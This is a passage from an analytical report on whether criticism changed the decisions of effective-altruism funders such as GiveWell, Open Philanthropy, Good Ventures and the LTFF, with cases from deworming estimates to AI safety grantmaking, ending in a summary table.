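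The critics pointed out that the measured gain shrank from one survey to the next. They calculated a decline of 12% a year, which cut the total benefit by 60%. On that estimate, nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended would have fallen below its funding threshold, which was ten times the value of giving poor people cash.

GiveWell had known about the decline but had never publicly explained why it ignored this. Alex Cohen, one of its senior researchers, replied that the decline deserved more weight, but that the critics were wrong to start it from the average gain. If gains shrink over time, the early ones must be above average, so Cohen suggested a starting figure twice as high. He expected GiveWell's estimate to fall by 10 to 30%. He wrote that if GiveWell had made this correction in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55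 million. McGuire later called the higher starting figure reasonable and added the smaller range to the top of the post.

In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen cut the estimated benefit of deworming by about 10%. GiveWell measured the benefit in units based on the logarithm of income. Over a working life, it was worth 0.115 units if the income gain stayed constant and 0.093 if the gain shrank. Cohen gave the two versions equal weight, which produced 0.104. Full weight on the shrinking version would have produced a cut of 19%. He called the choice of weights highly subjective. It rested partly on a quick look at ten other studies of childhood programmes and conditions, of which three suggested shrinking effects, two growing effects and five a mixture.

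All three conditions hold. The criticism came first, and Cohen wrote that GiveWell had made the adjustment "thanks to criticism" from the institute. The survey results had been available since late 2019, so GiveWell had had more than two years to make the correction unprompted. But the effect on grants was modest. GiveWell's estimate for one programme in Lagos fell from 9.9 times the value of cash to 8.9, which took it below the threshold, but in most places the correction was not decisive.

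Even sooner after the criticism, in August 2022, GiveWell made a larger change by removing four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* (Green, 2022) attributed the removal to new criteria requiring a high likelihood of significant impact, which deworming was too uncertain to meet. A 10% cut would not have justified the removal, and GiveWell still considered deworming in some locations one of the most cost-effective programmes it knew of. The stated reason does not support the link to the criticism that the timing suggests.

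### What GiveWell's contest altered

The deworming critique helped inspire GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest in autumn 2022. GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000 each, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 each, and $500 for each of the other 39 entries. It also gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 for its earlier work. The total was $119,500, nearly the same amount that the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest paid that year for criticism of effective altruism as a whole.

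GiveWell did much more with its contest entries. One researcher read all 49, split them into 100 suggestions, and recorded whether GiveWell planned to work on each and how urgently. But GiveWell did not expect the contest to change which programmes it recommended.

One winning entry, by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, proposed six changes to GiveWell's estimate for a programme that provides chlorine dispensers at water sources. GiveWell planned to accept some of them and expected its estimate to change by 5 to 10%. *Lookback*, GiveWell's later review of a grant to this programme, concluded that the grant was below GiveWell's current threshold. The entry had also made the programme look less cost-effective, but GiveWell was by then commissioning new surveys of how many people used the dispensers, so the reassessment cannot be attributed entirely to the contest.

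The other first prize went to Noah Haber, for a criticism that applies to any funder that ranks its options. When a funder compares many programmes using uncertain estimates, programmes whose estimates happened to be too high will be overrepresented at the top of its list. Haber recommended simulating the range of possible results for each programme and ranking the programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the value that 80% of the simulations exceed.

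GiveWell took a year to answer in full. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, it rejected Haber's pessimistic ranking. It already reduced doubtful inputs, for example by cutting the measured effect of deworming by 87%, and thought Haber's method would penalise the same uncertainty twice. It agreed to publish ranges for its most important inputs and, in some cases, for its final estimates, but did not expect this to change its grants much.

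GiveWell had paid for the criticism, agreed with part of it and announced a plan, but an anonymous reader later noticed that the ranges for the final estimates were still missing. Cohen agreed that GiveWell should have added them, apologised for the delay and thanked the reader for the nudge.

GiveWell's own staff redirected far more money than its outside critics did. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), about five researchers spent two weeks on each of four charities in 2023, or roughly 40 person-weeks. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. They predicted that fixing these would lead to $5 million to $40 million in new grants and prevent a similar amount in other grants.

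In December 2025, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* compared this prediction with the results. GiveWell estimated that the exercise had led to about $37 million in new grants and prevented about $20 million in others, a total equal to 17% of the $340 million it granted in 2024. Most of the effect came from checking disease estimates against more than one source. GiveWell also gave itself between 4 and 8 out of ten for its progress on each of the 14 problems. The dollar figures and scores are its own judgements, but they let readers see which problems remain.

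### Technical grants and the people to make them

The most direct admission of fault in AI safety funding concerns the number of people making technical grants. Ozzie Gooen complained on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy had given surprisingly little to technical AI safety and seemed to have only about one full-time grantmaker in the area. Favaloro, who made technical grants there, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving over the previous year or two. He blamed the shortage partly on difficulty hiring, but added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

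Favaloro said he was already working on a remedy. He had spent the past few months setting up a new team, had hired junior grantmakers, and expected to open a call for applications soon. Open Philanthropy kept to this plan, but had made it before Gooen complained.

Open Philanthropy had described the shortage more than a year earlier, in Ajeya Cotra's autumn 2023 recruitment post, *New roles on my team*. According to the post, three people who worked on technical grants had all left in 2021, and for a while nobody ran the whole programme. Holden Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones. Cotra took over in late 2022, but spent her first months on emergency grants to projects that had lost money when FTX collapsed. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022, and thought that more staff could easily double this.

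Giving had reached $46 million by 2024. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (2025) announced plans to give roughly $40 million more over five months, across 21 research areas. Substantially more was available if the applications were good enough. Applicants could start with a 300-word description of their idea. *$500M+/year in GCR spending*, a post by one of its AI governance grantmakers, advertised more jobs on the technical team.

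The October 2024 audit had included the complaint that very little money went to making AI systems safe. Some of the 21 areas in the 2025 call answer that complaint fairly well, including making AI models forget dangerous knowledge and finding alternatives to the usual way of training them to resist attacks. Others are for more testing. But Favaloro was probably already preparing the call when the audit appeared, and Open Philanthropy gave a different reason for the call. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) cites steady progress in AI and the many researchers who expected human-level systems within a decade.

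The $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 fits the complaint better, since Resolution works on alignment. It was larger than all of Coefficient's technical giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, also from 2026, invites founders to take on unsolved problems "that no one owns" rather than only choosing among applicants, but it does not mention criticism as a reason. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* attributes the change in its work since the early days to more capable AI, wider concern among experts and more good opportunities, which would have been reasons to spend more even without criticism.

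Rapid growth also makes critics look more influential than they are. Suppose a research topic received 20% of the $46 million in 2024 and 10% of the $157 million in 2025. Its funding would still have risen from $9.2 million to $15.7 million, and anyone who had asked for more would seem to have succeeded. A better test is whether the topic's share rose, but Coefficient's published totals do not show this.

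Complaints may have helped Open Philanthropy's technical team argue internally for more staff, but nobody there has said so. The evidence linking the critics to the growth in technical giving is therefore weak, even though the funder conceded their main point.

### Faults the LTFF's chair had already named

Bergal also chaired the LTFF from February 2021, and published an account of its problems when she stepped down in mid-2023. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Most of the managers worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week, alongside other jobs. Half of those who applied between January 2022 and April 2023 waited more than 29 days for an answer, and a few waited much longer.

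Bergal took much of the blame. Her biggest reform had replaced three application rounds a year with applications at any time. She thought Gooen had first suggested this, so it may be the clearest case of someone's advice changing how an AI safety fund worked. She believed the new system had brought in good projects that other funders missed. But it also replaced a few busy periods with hundreds of separate deadlines, which part-time managers struggled to meet. The fund had also lost much of its internal debate, and she compared it to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

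Several people had told her they were disappointed that the fund no longer published detailed reports on its grants. She had stopped requiring these reports because the managers were overwhelmed, and argued that making more good grants was worth more than explaining them. She expected the fund to report somewhat more often in future because it would need to raise more of its own money. That is a reasonable motive, since donors can ask for explanations in return, but the fund had stopped publishing reports again by mid-2026.

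GWWC's November 2023 report gave donors independent confirmation of the fund's slow replies and sparse records, but the fund's departing chair had already written about most of what the report found.

The LTFF's successor has a full-time head and has promised quarterly reports, which closely matches GWWC's criticisms. The changes match Bergal's account just as well, since she had listed hiring a full-time chair as one possible remedy. A former manager who replied to her also wanted full-time staff, recruited from a wider pool, and was sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. GWWC may have influenced the changes, but the insiders had reached the same conclusions first. The improvements also came three years later, in a new fund, after the LTFF's managers had closed the old one for other reasons.

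### The donors step back

Critics had mocked Open Philanthropy for funding the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford intended as a venue for events. In the organisation's review of 2023, Berger wrote that he should have objected to the grant when he was co-chief executive. He had judged that it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy, and had missed how an "effective altruist castle" would damage the reputations of people who had nothing to do with the decision. He was responding to the criticism, but he did not announce a new rule for such grants.

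In the same review, Berger announced a change that would matter more. Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved and would now have a say in some decisions that staff had recently made alone. Berger presented this mainly as a result of their renewed interest, especially Tuna's.

Later in 2024, Good Ventures decided to leave several areas and, by default, to stop entering new ones for the time being. Open Philanthropy reported that the abandoned areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, which was probably less than about $40 million a year, since it had given away more than $750 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. It also said it could no longer use Good Ventures' money to enter areas such as research into whether digital minds might deserve moral concern. A commenter understood that support for wild animals and invertebrates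 was ending too.

Moskovitz explained some of the reasons in the comments. He clarified that his earlier remark about reducing his exposure to attack referred to attacks from effective altruists, not from outsiders who might use his grants against him, as readers had assumed. Every area he funded took some of his energy, and he found this harder to give to causes he was not convinced by, such as insect welfare. He also mentioned his anxiety about retaliation for his political giving. He anticipated being asked why he and Tuna had not explained themselves more fully on the EA Forum, and answered that they had done so before.

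Moskovitz's comments suggest that criticism made the donors less willing to support contested work and less willing to discuss their reasons, which few of the critics wanted. His lack of conviction about some causes explains the withdrawal at least as well, so the link to criticism is only possible. He was describing arguments about what his giving should cover, many of them in his private messages. There is no sign that careful reviews of grants had the same effect.

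In the same discussion, Habryka told Moskovitz that many people at Open Philanthropy and its grantees had become more cautious because of his decisions. Moskovitz accepted that there appeared to be "a chilling effect" and said he had not intended it. He promised to try to reduce it if he could, but did not say how.

The withdrawal led to one reform critics had wanted for years. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that depending so heavily on one donor was a structural risk, and brought forward its plans to advise other donors, who now supply part of its money. Habryka, who had worked on ways to bring in more funders, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged these projects. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He recalled that when FTX arrived, he felt the movement was gaining more large donors, and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed.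 The critics were right about the weakness, but FTX's failure and Good Ventures' withdrawal gave Open Philanthropy more pressing reasons to address it than the criticism did.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course. It became willing to fund work on digital minds and to consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants and some work on long-run strategy and futurism. Open Philanthropy played down the practical effect because it was already sending more such projects to other donors.

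The decision on conservative policy work directly addresses the complaint Habryka made in his public exchange with Muehlhauser in late 2024. Of the changes in AI safety grants, this one seems the most likely to have been caused by an outside critic. But a Republican administration had taken office in January 2025, which gave anyone funding AI policy a strong reason to work with conservatives. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy publicly credited the critics.

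### Complaints that produced only explanations

Muehlhauser had written the post behind that exchange to correct misunderstandings about his team. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he also defended the team's preference for quiet work. He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and that public argument was only a small part of what was needed. His explanation was useful to critics who wanted more public campaigning, but he did not concede their point.

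Green-Lowe's 2025 call for scored rubrics also seems to have changed little. Open Philanthropy had already listed its six criteria in a request for AI governance proposals, but it has not announced a system for scoring proposals against them.

In 2024 another commenter accused Open Philanthropy of reducing a promised grant after the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported the same project. She soon corrected her account. SFF's money, about $200,000, had arrived while the project was still in talks with Open Philanthropy, which then subtracted it from the grant. Open Philanthropy had not broken a promise, but SFF's money had in effect gone to Open Philanthropy's other priorities. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that a funder should not fully offset another's money after agreeing to a grant, and asked for details. Open Philanthropy did not announce a policy for cases like this one,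 where the other funder's money arrived before the grant was agreed.

### What became of the 2022 contest's promises

The 2022 contest was supposed to have lasting effects beyond its prizes. Leech was helping to set up a public tracker of criticisms, the "EA Bug Tracker", but it seems never to have come into regular use. GiveWell's list of 100 suggestions did a similar job on a smaller scale, with the advantage that a GiveWell employee was responsible for it. A tracker for a whole movement has no obvious owner and no one assigned to close entries.

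The judges had encouraged Sempere to follow up on his private entry within 12 months, a period that ended in autumn 2023. Neither a report nor the entry appears to have become public, so readers cannot tell whether the organisation he criticised fixed the problem privately.

The contest does not seem to have run again. A reader who asked on the EA Forum whether there would be more prizes for red-teaming understood that the contest had ended because FTX sponsored it. FTX's collapse did remove the original source of money. But Open Philanthropy offered nearly twice as much prize money for its narrower contest on AI the following year, so the movement could have afforded another general contest if a sponsor had wanted one.

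### The cases compared

| Criticism | Funder's response | What changed | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming gains shrink over time | GiveWell accepted it in part | GiveWell cut its estimate by 10% | Strong |
| GiveWell handles uncertainty badly | It rejected the main proposal | It published more ranges, some of them late | Strong, but a small change |
| Too few technical AI safety grantmakers | Open Philanthropy agreed | New team, $40m call, much larger grants | Weak: hiring had already begun |
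| Too little money for making AI safe | An employee disputed it | Wider call in 2025; $160m for Resolution | Weak: better AI and more opportunities explain it |
| The LTFF is slow and records too little | Its chair had already admitted both | Successor has a full-time head and promises reports | Possible |
| The field depends on one donor | Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz agreed | More money from other donors | Weak: FTX's collapse and Good Ventures' retreat explain it |
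| Attacks on Moskovitz from within EA | He named them as a cost | Good Ventures left some areas | Possible |
| Good Ventures avoids conservative AI policy | Muehlhauser confirmed it in part | It considers more such grants case by case | Possible |
| Beliefs about AI, in the 2023 contest | Judges' views did not move "a ton" | No grant credited to the contest | None known |
| Funders should score applications | Open Philanthropy already listed criteria | No scoring system announced | None known |

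Both strong links between criticism and a funder's later changes involve GiveWell, whose published models let anyone calculate how much correcting an input should change an estimate. Someone who convinces Coefficient that it had overrated an alignment grant has no published figure to correct, and may never learn whether the criticism made the next grant smaller.

The table probably misses some influence for the same reason. If a grantmaker reads a critique and then turns down a similar project without saying why, outsiders can't see the critique's effect. Funders under political attack also have a reason not to say that a critic changed their minds. GiveWell, by contrast, asks the public for donations and advertises its openness, so it has a reason to thank its critics generously.
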